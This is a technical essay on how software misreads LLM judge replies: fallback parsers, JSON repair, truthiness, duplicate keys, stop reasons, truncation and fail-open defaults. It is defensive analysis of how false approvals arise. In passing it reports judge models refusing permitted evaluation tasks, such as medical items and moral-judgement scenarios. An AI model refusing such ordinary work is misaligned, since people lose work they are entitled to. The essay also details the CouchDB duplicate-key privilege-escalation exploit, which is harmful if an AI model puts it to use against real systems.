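If the reply has text around the JSON, `json.loads` rejects all of it. The next method in many cascades is to cut out the part that looks like JSON, often by taking everything from the first opening brace to the matching closing brace. This recovers a verdict from "Here is my review:" followed by an object. It also reads this refusal as an approval:

`I can't review this claim because the receipt is unreadable. The format you gave, {"approved": true, "reason": "Dinner is under the limit."}, has no option for that.`

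The only JSON in the reply is the example from the prompt, so the parser records the example's verdict and reason. Unless the company also kept the full reply, anyone who audits the log will see what looks like an ordinary approval with a plausible explanation.

The company's earlier prompt would have avoided this by accident, because its template, `{"decision": "approve" or "deny", "reason": "..."}`, is not valid JSON. The word `or` would have made `json.loads` reject the quotation. A filled-in example is usually clearer to the model, but it is also a complete verdict, so if the example is an approval, as it often is, quoting it produces a false approval.

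Code fences cause a related problem. The extractor in prompt_risk, a Python package, parses only the content of a fence if there is one and ignores the text outside it. It is documented as assuming that the reply contains exactly one JSON value. A refusal that quotes the template in a fence satisfies that assumption, so the extractor parses the template and ignores the refusal. A parser still needs to remove fences, since they caused most of the schema failures that Verma counted. Removing a fence only when it encloses the entire reply handles the common case without discarding any text.

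Some replies contain more than one object. The README of *json-from-llm*, a JavaScript package, gives a sample reply with "maybe {draft: 6}?" in its reasoning, followed by `{"score": 8, "reason": "clear"}` in a code fence. The package returns the score of 8. A parser that takes the first span in braces would select `{draft: 6}` instead. Ordinary JSON parsing would reject that span because the field name lacks quotation marks, but a parser that repairs such errors may well accept it.

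An Elixir module, AnanthaJson's *lib/anantha_json/response_parser.ex*, combines both steps. Its function `parse_first_with_key` extracts every JSON object from the reply, repairs each in turn, and returns the first that contains a given field. The documented repairs include adding missing quotation marks to field names. Consider this reply:

`Maybe {approved: true}? No, the receipt is from March. {"approved": false, "reason": "Old receipt."}`

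According to the module's documentation, a search for `approved` would return the draft. The same module's `parse` function is documented as returning the first complete object, but it takes the last item whenever the repair step produces a list. If the repair step returned both objects as a list, the search and `parse` would return opposite verdicts for the same reply.

Taking the last object is no safer in general, because an object's position doesn't reliably show whether it is the verdict, just as a word's position doesn't in free text. A model may deny a claim in JSON and then add a second object showing what it would return if the employee supplied a receipt.

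The pattern that cuts out the object can also match the wrong part of it. kerb, another Python package, tries the whole reply first, then the contents of any code fence, and then regular expressions. A comment in the source describes this last step as looking for the outermost braces, and the pattern for objects is:

```python
r"\{[^{}]*(?:\{[^{}]*\}[^{}]*)*\}"
```

Here `[^{}]*` stands for any run of text without braces, so the pattern allows an object to contain other objects, but those can't contain further ones. When a reply goes one level deeper, the pattern cannot match the outer object, and the search moves on to the next opening brace. Take this reply:

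`My review: {"status": "cannot_assess", "checks": {"approved": true, "limit": {"eur": 100}}}`

The pattern matches only `{"approved": true, "limit": {"eur": 100}}`. The extraction step has discarded the object's path, leaving valid JSON with `approved` at the top level, so even a caller that never searches nested data will read it as an approval.

### The parser in a prompt stress-testing study

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) describes a parser that combines span extraction, alternative field names and a keyword fallback. Broadwater sends the same safety-related prompts to four models many times to estimate how often each model fails. GPT-4o-mini acts as the judge and gives every reply one of five labels. Only `safe_coherent` counts as a pass, so a false approval would be a failure that the parser recorded as `safe_coherent`.

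The prompt tells the judge to return only JSON with the fields `label`, `confidence` and `reasoning`, but the study did not use structured output to enforce this. The parser reads the judge's reply in these steps:

1. It removes markdown fences.
2. It takes the first span in braces.
3. It parses that span with `json.loads`.
4. It maps common variants of field names to the expected ones, such as `classification` to `label` and `explanation` to `reasoning`.
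5. If parsing fails, it searches the text for one of the allowed labels.
6. If it finds none, it assigns `unknown`, with a confidence of 0.0 and no reasoning.

An `unknown` counts as a failure and scores 0.0, so an unreadable judgement can only make the tested model look less safe. This is a cautious choice for a safety study, though it could exaggerate a model's failure rate if the judge often broke format. It had no effect here, because none of the 72,620 judgements was `unknown`.

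That zero means that the parser always found a label, but some of the labels may have been wrong. Broadwater gives no separate count of labels that came from the text search. That search could go wrong if the judge quoted the template in its prompt, which lists the labels with vertical bars between them. The quotation would be invalid JSON, so the parser would fall back to the text search. The first label in the template is `safe_coherent`, so if the search tries the labels in that order, it would record a pass.

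There is little reason to think this happened often. The judge had a simple task, and a manual review checked the labels of 100 randomly chosen judgements against the rubric. A review of that size would probably catch a common error but could easily miss a rare one.

The label names also rule out the substring error that matched CORRECT inside INCORRECT, because no failing label contains `safe_coherent`. `harmful` does occur inside `mixed_gibberish_harmful`, but both are failing labels.

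### Alternative names for a field

A list of accepted field names is a *key alias* list. Mapping `classification` to `label`, as Broadwater does, adds little risk as long as the parser still insists on one of the five labels, because no other field is likely to contain the string `safe_coherent`. The risk is much greater with generic names and values:

```python
for key in ("approved", "status", "valid", "ok"):
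    if key in data:
        return data[key] in (True, "approved", "ok", "success")
```

The reply `{"status": "ok", "finding": "The dinner is over the limit."}` passes, even though `status` probably means the review ran without errors. So does `{"valid": true, "finding": "The receipt is valid, but the claim is late."}`. A developer presumably added each name to the list because it held the verdict in a particular reply, but a recursive search will accept any of the four names at any depth.

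In some fields, such as `violation`, `flagged` or `rejected`, `false` means approval. The documentation for *Module judge*, part of a Rust toolkit for building agents, describes a parser that scans the reply for the Boolean in a `violation` field and falls back to labels such as "invalid" and "unsafe". A parser that searches for signs of a violation needs a separate result for replies that contain none. Otherwise it counts a refusal as a pass, even though the judge made no assessment. *adk-eval 1.0.0*, another Rust package for judging replies, first tries function calling, which returns the verdict as separate fields, and falls back to what its documentation calls a "lenient parser".

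### Turning the value into a Boolean

Even when the parser finds the right field, the value may have the wrong type. Models sometimes write `"approved": "false"`, with quotation marks that turn the Boolean into a string. In Python, `bool("false")` is `True`, because the function checks only whether the string is empty. An `if` statement applies the same rule, so this code pays the claim:

```python
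data = {"approved": "false"}
if data["approved"]:
    pay(claim)
```

Programmers call this property *truthiness*. Every non-empty string is truthy, including "deny", "pending" and "null", and so is every non-empty object. If a model adds an explanation to the field, as in `"approved": {"value": false, "why": "No receipt"}`, the program pays that claim too.

Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types, converts values more carefully. In its default *lax* mode, according to Pydantic's *Conversion Table*, a Boolean field accepts the numbers 0 and 1 and a short list of strings such as "yes", "no", "true" and "false". In *strict* mode it accepts only real Booleans. The results differ as follows, with false approvals in bold:

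| Value of `approved` | Python's `bool()` | Pydantic, lax | Pydantic, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | True | True | True |
| `"false"` | **True** | False | error |
| `"no"` | **True** | False | error |
| `"pending"` | **True** | error | error |
| `"yes, with a receipt"` | **True** | error | error |
| `{"value": false}` | **True** | error | error |
| `1` | True | True | error |

Lax conversion is much less dangerous than plain truthiness, and it correctly converts the strings "false" and "no" to `False`. But it can give the wrong result for the number 1. If the field holds the number of receipts approved out of three, 1 means that two failed, but lax mode converts it to `True`. The same would happen to the lowest score on a 1-to-5 scale if an alias list mapped a score to `approved`.

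### When the field is missing

A model that cannot review a claim may return `{"error": "The receipt is unreadable."}`. This is valid JSON without any verdict, and the result depends on the default value in the code. Each of these lines turns it into an approval:

```python
approved = data.get("approved", True)
approved = not data.get("violations", [])
approved = all(c["approved"] for c in data.get("checks", []))
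```

A code reviewer would probably question the `True` in the first line. The other two lines are easier to miss, since an empty list is a natural default for a list. The second line treats a missing list of violations as a list without violations. The third line approves a reply with no list of checks because Python's `all` returns `True` for an empty list, which has no failing items. It would also approve a reply containing `"checks": []` from a model that had run no checks.

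AnanthaJson's `parse_and_extract` has a similar gap. When the reply parses but lacks the requested field, the function reports success and returns `nil`, Elixir's empty value. Elixir treats `nil` as false in a condition, so a caller that asks for `violation` and rejects only if the result is true would approve the claim.

Some libraries fill in missing values themselves. If a reply lacks a required field, llmjson, an R package that repairs JSON from models, adds the field with the developer's default or a default for its type. Validators normally reject such a reply, so a developer who is used to them will expect llmjson to do the same.

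### Repairing broken JSON

Repair libraries fix JSON that the standard parser rejects. One for Python is Baccianella's *json_repair* (2025), which tries the standard parser first and runs its own only if that fails. Developers use it on replies from models. For example, the response utilities in the ffai package use it to read JSON. According to the *json_repair* documentation, models' mistakes are usually simple enough to fix "without destroying the content".

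Many mistakes, such as a trailing comma or single quotation marks around a field name, leave no doubt about what the model meant. But nobody can tell what the rest of an unfinished reply would have been. Even so, the first example in the documentation of *json_repair* is an object with no closing brace that ends in `"ok":true`, and the library closes it and returns `'ok': True`. The JavaScript library jsonrepair also lists truncated JSON among the problems it fixes.

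Suppose a model approves a claim on condition that a manager signs it, but the reply stops early:

`{"approved": true, "reason": "Under the limit.", "only_if":`

`json.loads` raises an error, which signals that something is wrong. According to its documentation, *json_repair* fills in missing values with defaults such as an empty string or `null`. The repaired object would then have `approved` set to true and an empty `only_if`, so even a program that checks for conditions before paying would find none. The same would happen if the reply had stopped a few characters earlier, before `only_if`, because the object would then have no condition at all.

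The library can also use a JSON schema to guide the repair. An optional "salvage" mode fills a missing required field when it can infer what the documentation calls a safe value, which may be the first entry in the field's list of allowed values. If the schema lists `"approve"` before `"deny"`, a reply without a decision would presumably become an approval. Listing `"deny"` first would produce false denials instead. "Safe" can only mean that the value satisfies the schema, since the library has no information about what an approval does.

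*json_repair*'s strict mode raises an error on structural faults, including duplicate field names, missing colons and several top-level values. The documented list of faults doesn't include a missing closing brace, so developers should test whether strict mode rejects an unfinished reply before they rely on it. Strict mode also cannot be combined with a schema. Skipping the standard parser to save time is also risky because, according to the README, running valid JSON through the repair code can change its structure or values.

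Repair is worth these risks only if it would help often enough. Invalid syntax was rare for most models in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, so a parser that rejected every reply with a syntax error would usually lose few verdicts. The system could resend those requests or pass the claims to a person.

### Duplicate field names

A model writes its reply from start to finish and can't go back to change a field. If it reconsiders partway through, it may write the field again:

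`{"approved": true, "reason": "Under the limit, but the receipt is from March.", "approved": false}`

Python's `json.loads` accepts this without an error and keeps the last value, `False`. Many parsers also keep only the last value, but others may keep the first, return every value or report an error. Bray recommends that names within an object be unique but does not require it, and calls the behaviour of software that receives duplicates "unpredictable". In October 2025 a reader reported the recommendation as an error because ECMA-404, a parallel standard for JSON, has no such rule, but Andy Newton rejected the report the next day (RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2025).

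The strict mode of *json_repair* may miss duplicate keys in otherwise valid JSON. According to its documentation, the library runs the standard parser first and returns the result if parsing succeeds. Python's standard parser accepts duplicate keys, so catching them would require the option that skips this first step.

A parser that always keeps the last value at least treats every such reply the same way. The problem is worse when two programs read the same reply with different parsers. CouchDB, a database that stores JSON documents, had the same kind of parser mismatch well before anyone used language models for decisions.

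CouchDB kept its user accounts as JSON documents and let people create their own, but only administrators could assign roles. To enforce this, it passed each new document to a validation script in JavaScript. The rest of the database used a parser written in Erlang. Max Justicz, who discovered the flaw, explained in *Remote Code Execution in CouchDB* (2017) how to get past the check with a document that contained the `roles` field twice:

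```json
"roles": ["_admin"],
"roles": []
```

The JavaScript parser kept only the last value, so the validation script found an empty list and accepted the document. The Erlang parser kept both values, but the field lookup function returned the first, so the rest of the database treated the new user as an administrator. Administrators could configure CouchDB to run programs on the server, so an attacker could also take control of the machine.

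Apache CouchDB's official advisory, *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), rated the flaw critical and listed every version as affected. The developers fixed it in versions 1.7.1 and 2.1.1 by making the Erlang code keep the last value, as JavaScript does. Justicz first wrote that an attacker could have used the flaw to alter packages in the main npm registry, which distributes JavaScript code. He then corrected himself, because the registry had used its own login system since 2015.

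CouchDB's administration page read the account through JavaScript, so it showed the attacker's roles as empty. An expense-review system could have the same problem. If its payment service kept the first `approved` value and its audit page kept the last, the service could pay a claim that the page showed as denied. The CouchDB attack needed someone to write the duplicate on purpose, but a model could produce one by correcting itself.

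None of the model-reply parsers named here has documentation of a real false approval caused by a nested search, a quoted template or a repaired reply. This is weak evidence of safety, since such a report would more likely appear in an issue tracker than in documentation. The closest case is *trusty-review 0.4.0*, a code-review tool. Its original specification required approval whenever parsing failed, but its developers later reversed the rule.

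## Refusals, empty replies and truncated replies

A fallback cascade can also record an approval when the reply contains nothing to search. If a provider's filter stops a reply, or the reply reaches the token cap, the text may be empty or end mid-sentence. The stop reason usually indicates why, but many programs discard it before the parser runs. The example replies and code are constructed unless the text names a source.

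### Signals outside the text

Every reply from Anthropic's Messages API has a `stop_reason` field. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers to check it before deciding whether to use the reply, continue the conversation, retry or switch to another model. The value `end_turn` means the model finished normally, and `refusal` means it refused. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. A separate field, `stop_details`, gives a category and an explanation.

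Other providers use different names. Bellibatlu and colleagues list the values that their benchmark, JudgeSense, accepts as refusals:

| API | Sign of a refusal |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | `stop_reason` is `refusal` |
| OpenAI-compatible | `finish_reason` is `content_filter` |
| Google | `SAFETY` or `RECITATION` |

The code keeps these values in one place, ignores letter case and stores the original string with every call. If it recognised only one provider's value, it would report a refusal rate of zero for all the others. A company that changes providers can miss refusals in the same way, because a check for `refusal` never matches `content_filter`. JudgeSense included no OpenAI models, so its results don't show how often OpenAI's filter stops a judge.

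None of the values in the table covers a reply that hit the token cap, which needs its own check. A program can avoid listing every kind of failure by accepting only the value for normal completion:

```python
if response.stop_reason != "end_turn":
    return "undecided"
```

This also handles any value that the provider adds later. If the model returns its verdict through a function call, the check has to allow for a different value for normal completion.

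### One refused claim, from filter to payment

An employee claims €84 for a dinner, and the scan of the receipt also shows a medical prescription. The provider's filter stops the reply. The company's program reads replies with these two functions:

```python
def ask(request):
    response = client.messages.create(**request)
    return "".join(b.text for b in response.content if b.type == "text")

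def is_approved(text):
    try:
        return json.loads(text)["decision"] == "approve"
    except Exception:
        return "deny" not in text.lower()
```

The developer wrote the last line after reading the logs. Most of the malformed replies were approvals with extra text, and every denial contained the word "deny".

1. The provider returns status 200, a `stop_reason` of `refusal` and an empty list of content.
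2. The HTTP library reports success, so the program neither retries nor raises an alert.
3. `ask` joins the text of zero blocks and returns an empty string. The stop reason is lost at this point.
4. `json.loads` raises an error on the empty string. The fallback looks for "deny", doesn't find it and returns `True`.
5. The program pays €84 and logs an approval without a reason.

A fallback that searched for "approve" would have denied the claim instead. After step 3, no parser could have got this right, because an empty string looks the same whether it came from a filter, a token cap or a bug.

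Streaming, in which the provider sends the reply in pieces as the model writes it, makes a worse outcome possible. Since Claude 4, Anthropic has run classifiers that can end a stream partway through, and the stop reason arrives in an event called `message_delta`. By then the program may already have received this:

`{"decision": "approve", "reason": "The prescription`

A program that collects the text and ignores the other events keeps an approval that the provider has withdrawn. A strict JSON parser would still reject the fragment, but a repair library or a keyword search could accept it and trigger a payment.

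Sometimes the provider's library makes the stop reason hard to find. Anthropic's *Stop reasons*, a page on its toolkit for building agents, explains that developers once had to turn on partial streaming and search the events by hand to detect a refusal. The toolkit now puts `stop_reason` on the final result. The page's sample function returns `None` for a refusal and the reply text otherwise. That is enough for its example, which summarises an article, but a function that reads verdicts needs a further check, because the sample would treat a reply cut off at the token cap as ordinary text.

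### Refusals in the model's own words

A model can also decline in ordinary prose. Because the reply is complete, it may well have the normal stop reason, and then only the text shows that it contains no verdict.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios. In each one, a person either helps or refuses to help someone else, and the model has to call that person "good" or "bad" and write nothing more. The parser reads the first non-empty paragraph of the reply. It records "good" if the paragraph contains "good" but not "bad", and "bad" if it contains "bad" but not "good". It gives "neutral" a score halfway between the two and counts anything else as invalid.

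Three models had a high share of invalid answers, for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined, in one case writing "I cannot provide a judgment of 'good' or 'bad'". Phi-4 also tended to avoid the question, for example by listing ethical perspectives. Llama 2 13B usually gave a verdict but added an explanation containing both "good" and "bad". A fourth model, Gemma 2 27B, failed less often and sometimes returned no text.

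A better parser could recover the verdicts from Llama 2 13B but nothing from the refusals, so a developer who sees only the total rate of invalid answers can't tell whether the parser needs work. The parser handled Claude's refusal correctly because the sentence happened to name both options. If the model had written "I can't call Wei a good person on this evidence", the same rule would have recorded "good".

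Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 also refused to answer more often when the person had not helped, and when the scenario did not spell out the costs and benefits of helping. Leaving out the invalid answers therefore removes more of these cases than others.

Other replies begin like a refusal and then answer the question. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, met many of these when they asked three models, now old, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. GPT-4o would sometimes explain at length why it could not predict this, and then write that if it had to choose, the answer was "yes". The researchers call this a soft refusal. They first tried an existing method that searches for refusal phrases, but it classified many soft refusals as refusals. Their own parser works in this order:

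1. It removes punctuation and phrases such as "yes or no", which mention the options without choosing one.
2. It looks for phrases that give an answer, such as "would be yes" or "is no", and returns that answer if it finds one.
3. It looks for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and returns a refusal if it finds one.
4. It returns the first "yes" or "no" in the text, or a refusal if there is neither.

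Mallari and colleagues checked the results by hand and found them almost perfect. The order suited their study because searching for refusals first would have discarded real answers. For an expense reviewer, the opposite error, counting a refusal as an answer, is worse. The table shows the results of applying the published steps, and a version with steps 2 and 3 swapped, to four constructed replies in which "yes" means approve. False approvals are in bold.

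| Reply | Answers first | Refusals first |
|---|---|---|
| I can't be certain from a scan, but my answer would be yes. | yes | refusal |
| I cannot tell whether the answer is yes. | **yes** | refusal |
| I'm sorry, I cannot review medical documents. With a clean receipt, my answer would be yes. | **yes** | refusal |
| I'm unable to give a yes without the receipt. | **yes** | **yes** |

If the parser searches for refusals first, it avoids two of the three false approvals but misses the one real approval. It mistakes the last reply for an approval in either order, because "unable" is not among the published refusal phrases.

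A change to the prompt can also change how often a model refuses. When Mallari and colleagues added photographs of defendants, GPT-4o refused most of the time until they added a system prompt telling it that it was a judge who had to decide. A company that edits its prompt could therefore see refusals appear or disappear even if the claims stayed the same.

### How often judges refuse

JudgeSense counts a reply as a refusal only if the provider marks it as one. If a judge model refuses in ordinary text without that mark, the reply is counted as malformed, because the strict parser never assigns such a reply the nearest label.

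In the medical task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the calls, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Almost every other combination of judge and task had a refusal rate of zero. A company could therefore test a judge on ordinary claims, find no refusals, and then get many once employees submit medical receipts.

Refusals can also distort the measurement of other errors. If Bellibatlu and colleagues had counted Sonnet's refusals as malformed, they would have reported that 41.7% of its replies broke the format. The correct figure, for the calls it did not refuse, was 22.4%. A developer who saw 41.7% would probably add fallbacks, which could produce a verdict from a refusal that doesn't contain one.

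Part of the 22.4% came from the instructions. Sonnet received two wordings for each item, and one produced malformed output in 32.7% of calls and the other in 12.2%. Two of the five instruction templates for this task don't require a single letter as the answer, which may explain much of the gap. Stricter wording can reduce malformed output, but there is no reason to expect it to affect a filter.

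The missing verdicts also come from particular kinds of cases. All three Claude judges answered under both wordings for only 187 of the 250 medical items. In expense review, refusals would affect employees with medical costs most. The problem could be more serious for a guard model. If the provider's filter blocks the most harmful texts before the guard model can label them, and the program treats a missing label as "safe", the program will let those texts through.

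Retrying on another model, as Anthropic advises, may recover many of these verdicts, since Haiku answered prompts that Sonnet refused. The second model needs testing too, because it will then judge the most sensitive claims.

### A schema with no way to decline

Structured output removes most malformed replies. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* (November 2025 version, when the feature was in beta) states that *constrained decoding* makes replies comply with the schema. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema before the program picks one.

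Schema-constrained decoding controls which token may come next, but it can't guarantee that another token will follow. If a filter or token cap stops the reply, the program may receive only the beginning of a valid object, so it still has to check the stop reason.

The schema also affects how the model itself can decline. Suppose it allows only `approve` and `deny`, and the model can't read the receipt. In free text it might begin with "I can't assess this claim", but the schema requires an opening brace, so that sentence is impossible from the first character. When the model reaches the decision, it has to write one of the two words. If it gives "approve" a probability of *p* and "deny" a probability of *q*, and each is a single token, then after the decoder removes everything else,

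probability of approval = *p* / (*p* + *q*).

With 3% for "approve", 2% for "deny" and 95% for other continuations such as "cannot", the model approves 60% of the time. At temperature zero, the setting that always takes the most probable token, it approves every time. These numbers are made up, but they show how a small leaning between two unlikely answers can decide the outcome. The reply might be:

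`{"decision": "approve", "reason": "The receipt is unreadable, so I cannot assess the claim."}`

A parser that records an approval here has read the decision field correctly, so this is not a false approval in the sense used so far. The error is in the schema, and its only trace, if the model leaves one, is in a free-text field that programs rarely check.

Models sometimes give an answer outside the listed options when the format allows it. In JudgeSense, five judges sometimes replied UNCLEAR when asked to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in four calls that asked for YES or NO, although none of the prompts offered that word. Pires and colleagues wrote a rule for "neutral" even though their prompt allowed only "good" and "bad". A strict schema would have turned all of these replies into ordinary ratings or verdicts.

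There is little evidence about which verdict a model picks when it can't decline. *Pinned and Still Unstable* moved its judges from free text to a schema, but both versions offered the same answers (A, B or tie), so the change removed no option. The paper also notes earlier findings that format restrictions can change models' performance on reasoning tasks. A direct test would send a model the same unreadable receipts under two schemas, one with only `approve` and `deny` and one that adds `cannot_assess`, and compare the number of approvals. Without such a test, a developer has no basis for assuming that a model will deny when it can't assess a receipt.

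Adding `cannot_assess` to the schema gives the model a valid way to decline. It doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

### Truncated replies

The 24% failure rate in the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a rate of about zero on the same task. Each judge had to compare two answers. Explanations for this kind of task normally run to a few hundred tokens, far below the cap of 4,096. The paper attributes the long replies to repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same passage until something stops it. It suggests that an unusual setting may have caused the loops: Gemini could use only 128 tokens for internal reasoning, the minimum it accepts.

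Retrying a request would not always have helped. The pilot ran every comparison ten times, and one failed every time. If each call had failed independently with a probability of 24%, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been less than one in a million. Most comparisons kept at least nine of their ten verdicts, so a minority must have accounted for most of the losses, although the paper found no identifiable type of prompt behind the failures.

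The schema that solved the problem requires an explanation followed by a verdict, and the Claude judges had to return the same two fields through a function call. A loop inside the explanation would still have hit the cap, so the paper infers that the schema also made loops less likely to start. It recommends schemas for all such judges, though its own setup kept text parsing as a fallback. In a payment system, that fallback could bring back the errors the schema had removed.

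Truncation leads to a false approval when the part that survives contains an approval. Suppose the expense prompt asks for an assessment of each item and then a verdict, and the reply stops early:

`Dinner: approve. Taxi: approve. Hotel:`

If a reply is cut off after the model has approved only some of the items in a claim, a parser that takes the last match records an approval for the whole claim. Putting the verdict first makes it more likely to survive truncation, but the model then has to give it before working through the items, and truncation may remove a later correction.

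A very low token cap creates fragments like this even when the model behaves normally. The cap cuts off a judge that starts with a few words of introduction, and the program keeps the fragment as its answer. To avoid this, JudgeSense gave every judge 1,024 tokens for answers that needed only one. A generous cap costs nothing extra when the model answers in one word, since providers charge for the tokens a model writes.

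Batches add another risk, because one missing answer can shift every later label to the wrong item. JudgeSense also ran one judge through an agent tool that sent 50 items at a time, and one batch came back with eight answers missing. Bellibatlu and colleagues rejected the batch for this reason and sent it again. A company would have the same problem if it sent 50 claims in one request and matched the verdicts to them by position. If the model skipped claim 12, that claim would get the verdict for claim 13, and every later verdict would also move up by one. Each verdict would still be valid on its own, so checking the form of individual verdicts would miss the error. Asking the model to repeat each claim's number next to its verdict lets the program detect the gap.

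### Valid JSON with empty fields

A reply can also finish normally, parse without an error and still contain no judgement. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* tested eight judges on code comments that other models had written in five languages. The judges had to return JSON that identified errors from a list of 26 types.

The worst case was Qwen3-VL-235B with *chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. More than 60% of its replies on Polish comments and more than 80% on Dutch comments were valid JSON with empty fields. With the same prompting in Greek, many of its replies failed to parse. Nearly all of its replies parsed in most other settings, so a test in English alone would have revealed little of the problem.

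The study also measured ordinary parsing failures, which affected more than 20% of prompts for GPT-OSS 20B. Across the judges, the causes included broken JSON, repetition loops that ended in truncation, and refusals that lacked the required structure.

Empty fields are especially dangerous when a program treats an empty list of violations as approval, as with this reply:

`{"violations": [], "notes": ""}`

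The stop reason is normal whether or not the model checked anything, and a schema that requires a list of violations accepts an empty list. If the judge in the Dutch test had been reviewing claims in this format, the program could have approved more than 80% of them without a review. A separate `decision` field limited to fixed values would rule out the empty reply, but if those values are only `approve` and `deny`, a model that has checked nothing must still return one of them.

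## Choosing what happens when no verdict can be read

When every method of reading the verdict has failed, the program can approve the claim, deny it, record it as undecided and pass it to a person, or ask the model again. The replies and costs below are made-up examples unless a source is given.

### Four options

Approving claims when no verdict can be read keeps work moving during an outage. If 95% of all claims are valid, and those with unreadable replies are as likely to be valid as the rest, 95% of these approvals will do no harm. But the company will pay the other 5% without any check, and its records will show reviews that never took place.

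Denying a claim when the reply is unreadable avoids paying invalid claims, but it forces employees with valid claims to appeal denials that weren't based on a review. The denial rate also becomes less useful to the finance department because it counts unreadable replies along with bad claims.

Recording the claim as undecided is the only one of these three outcomes that keeps the record accurate. It takes staff time and delays payment, and every program that receives the result has to handle a third value. That value has to be chosen carefully. According to GitHub's *status checks*, GitHub Actions treats an automated check's "neutral" conclusion as a success for dependent checks, so "neutral" is unsafe for an undecided result even though the name seems to fit. "action_required" is safer, since it usually means that someone must look at the change before it can merge. Harness' *GitHub results,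 comments, and checks* describes a code-review product with a separate `error` state for a criterion that received no verdict. Its API also returns `error` for a check that is still running, so a program that queries it too early can mistake an unfinished review for a failed one.

Retrying takes little compute and fixes random formatting errors, but the retry can fail too, so the system still needs a rule for what to do then. One comparison in the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* failed ten times out of ten. Retrying until a verdict appears also raises the chance of an approval. Suppose a model approves an unclear claim in 10% of calls and gives no readable verdict in the other 90%. Allowing up to four calls raises the chance of approval from 10% to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), even though the model is no more likely to approve the claim on any one call.

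Switching to a second model can fail less visibly. vinayvobbili's *the day my ai soc went quiet* describes an automated security system that stopped posting its verdicts to a team's chat room one afternoon. The main model's host had failed, and the software had switched to a backup that answered every request with status 200 and an empty verdict. The rest of the pipeline treated an empty verdict as "nothing to report", so it raised no error. The fix was a single check for empty output.

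### How trusty-review came to approve unreadable replies

trusty-review is an open-source tool that sends a proposed code change on GitHub to a model for review. It has five verdicts: APPROVE, APPROVE* (approve with reservations), REQUEST_CHANGES, BLOCK and UNKNOWN. Its parser first tries to read the whole reply as JSON, then looks for a fenced block of JSON, and finally searches the end of the reply for one of the five words.

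Rule REV-130 of the original specification required the tool to approve when all three methods failed to find a verdict in the reply. The reason, according to a comment in version 0.3.3 of trusty-review, was that "a pipeline failure must never block a merge". Version 0.2.0 already implemented the rule, so an empty reply produced APPROVE with no findings, though the parser also set a flag, `is_fail_safe`, to show that the verdict was a default.

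Another line in the same parser approved without setting the flag. After reading valid JSON, the parser compared the verdict with its list of five words, and if the word was not on the list, it used this default:

```rust
parse_verdict_string(&block.verdict).unwrap_or(Verdict::Approve)
```

The parser would have turned the reply `{"verdict": "REJECT"}` into an approval. The JSON is valid and the model's meaning is clear, but REJECT isn't one of the five accepted words. The parser would also have left `is_fail_safe` as false, so the approval would have looked like the model's own verdict.

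In version 0.3.4 of trusty-review, the code that ran after the parser treated failed calls and unreadable replies differently. If the call to the model failed, the program recorded APPROVE with an error message but never posted it to GitHub, and it released its lock on that commit so that a later attempt could run. If the model replied but the parser couldn't read the reply, the approval went on to the normal posting step. REV-130 was meant to keep failures from holding up merges, yet a provider outage, the most obvious failure of that kind, never led to a posted approval. According to a comment in the same file, a review that stops before it has a real verdict must never go live. The developers had applied that rule to failed calls but not to failed parsing.

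They had also already built a way to report that no review took place. The tool relies on two other services for context about the code, and when a required one was down, version 0.3.4 skipped the review and recorded UNKNOWN. The source documentation for *trusty-review 0.4.0* explains that a review without this context gives false confidence, so a skipped review must not count as an approval. The same argument applies at least as well when the tool cannot read a verdict from the reply.

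Ticket #1241 reversed REV-130. *trusty-review 0.4.0* calls the silent approval a "safety hole" in its comments because it posts "a green GitHub check for a review that never actually happened". An empty reply, a reply without a recognisable verdict and an unlisted word inside valid JSON now produce UNKNOWN, which, according to the comments, never counts as approval to merge.

The comments mention no incident of a bad change being merged this way, and two features limited the risk. According to the README of *trusty-review 0.4.0*, the tool posts nothing to GitHub by default, so false approvals could reach a pull request only where posting was on. The tool also uses structured output, and the developers wrote in the older versions that they no longer expected parse failures in normal operation. This was too optimistic, since a filter or token cap can still leave an empty or partial reply.

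### The keyword search that remains

Version 0.4.0 changed the default but kept the search for verdict words. The search covers the last fifth of the reply or the last 200 bytes, whichever is longer, so it covers all of a short reply. It is case-sensitive, matches substrings, and checks for the words in this order: BLOCK, REQUEST_CHANGES, APPROVE*, APPROVE, UNKNOWN.

Take the reply "UNKNOWN: cannot APPROVE without tests".

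1. The reply isn't empty, so the parser continues.
2. It doesn't start with a brace, so the parser doesn't try to read it as JSON.
3. It contains no fenced block.
4. The keyword search doesn't find BLOCK, REQUEST_CHANGES or APPROVE*. It finds APPROVE and returns Approve, without ever testing for UNKNOWN.
5. The parser returns the approval with `is_fail_safe` set to false.

The table gives the results for this reply and five others, with false approvals in bold. These results follow from the published code and are not reported incidents.

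| Reply | Word found | Verdict | Marked as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cannot APPROVE this change | APPROVE | **Approve** | no |
| DISAPPROVE | APPROVE | **Approve** | no |
| UNKNOWN: cannot APPROVE without tests | APPROVE | **Approve** | no |
| I cannot approve this change | none | Unknown | yes |
| `{"verdict": "APPROVE", "summary": "Adds a ret` | APPROVE | Approve | no |
| APPROVE. This should UNBLOCK the release. | BLOCK | Block | no |

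The first and fourth replies differ only in capitalization. The fourth avoids a false approval only because it happens to use lower case, and a model that has just read a list of verdicts in capitals may well repeat them in capitals when it explains why it can't choose one. Testing for UNKNOWN before APPROVE would correct the result for the third reply but not for the first two, which show the negation and substring errors that any keyword search can make.

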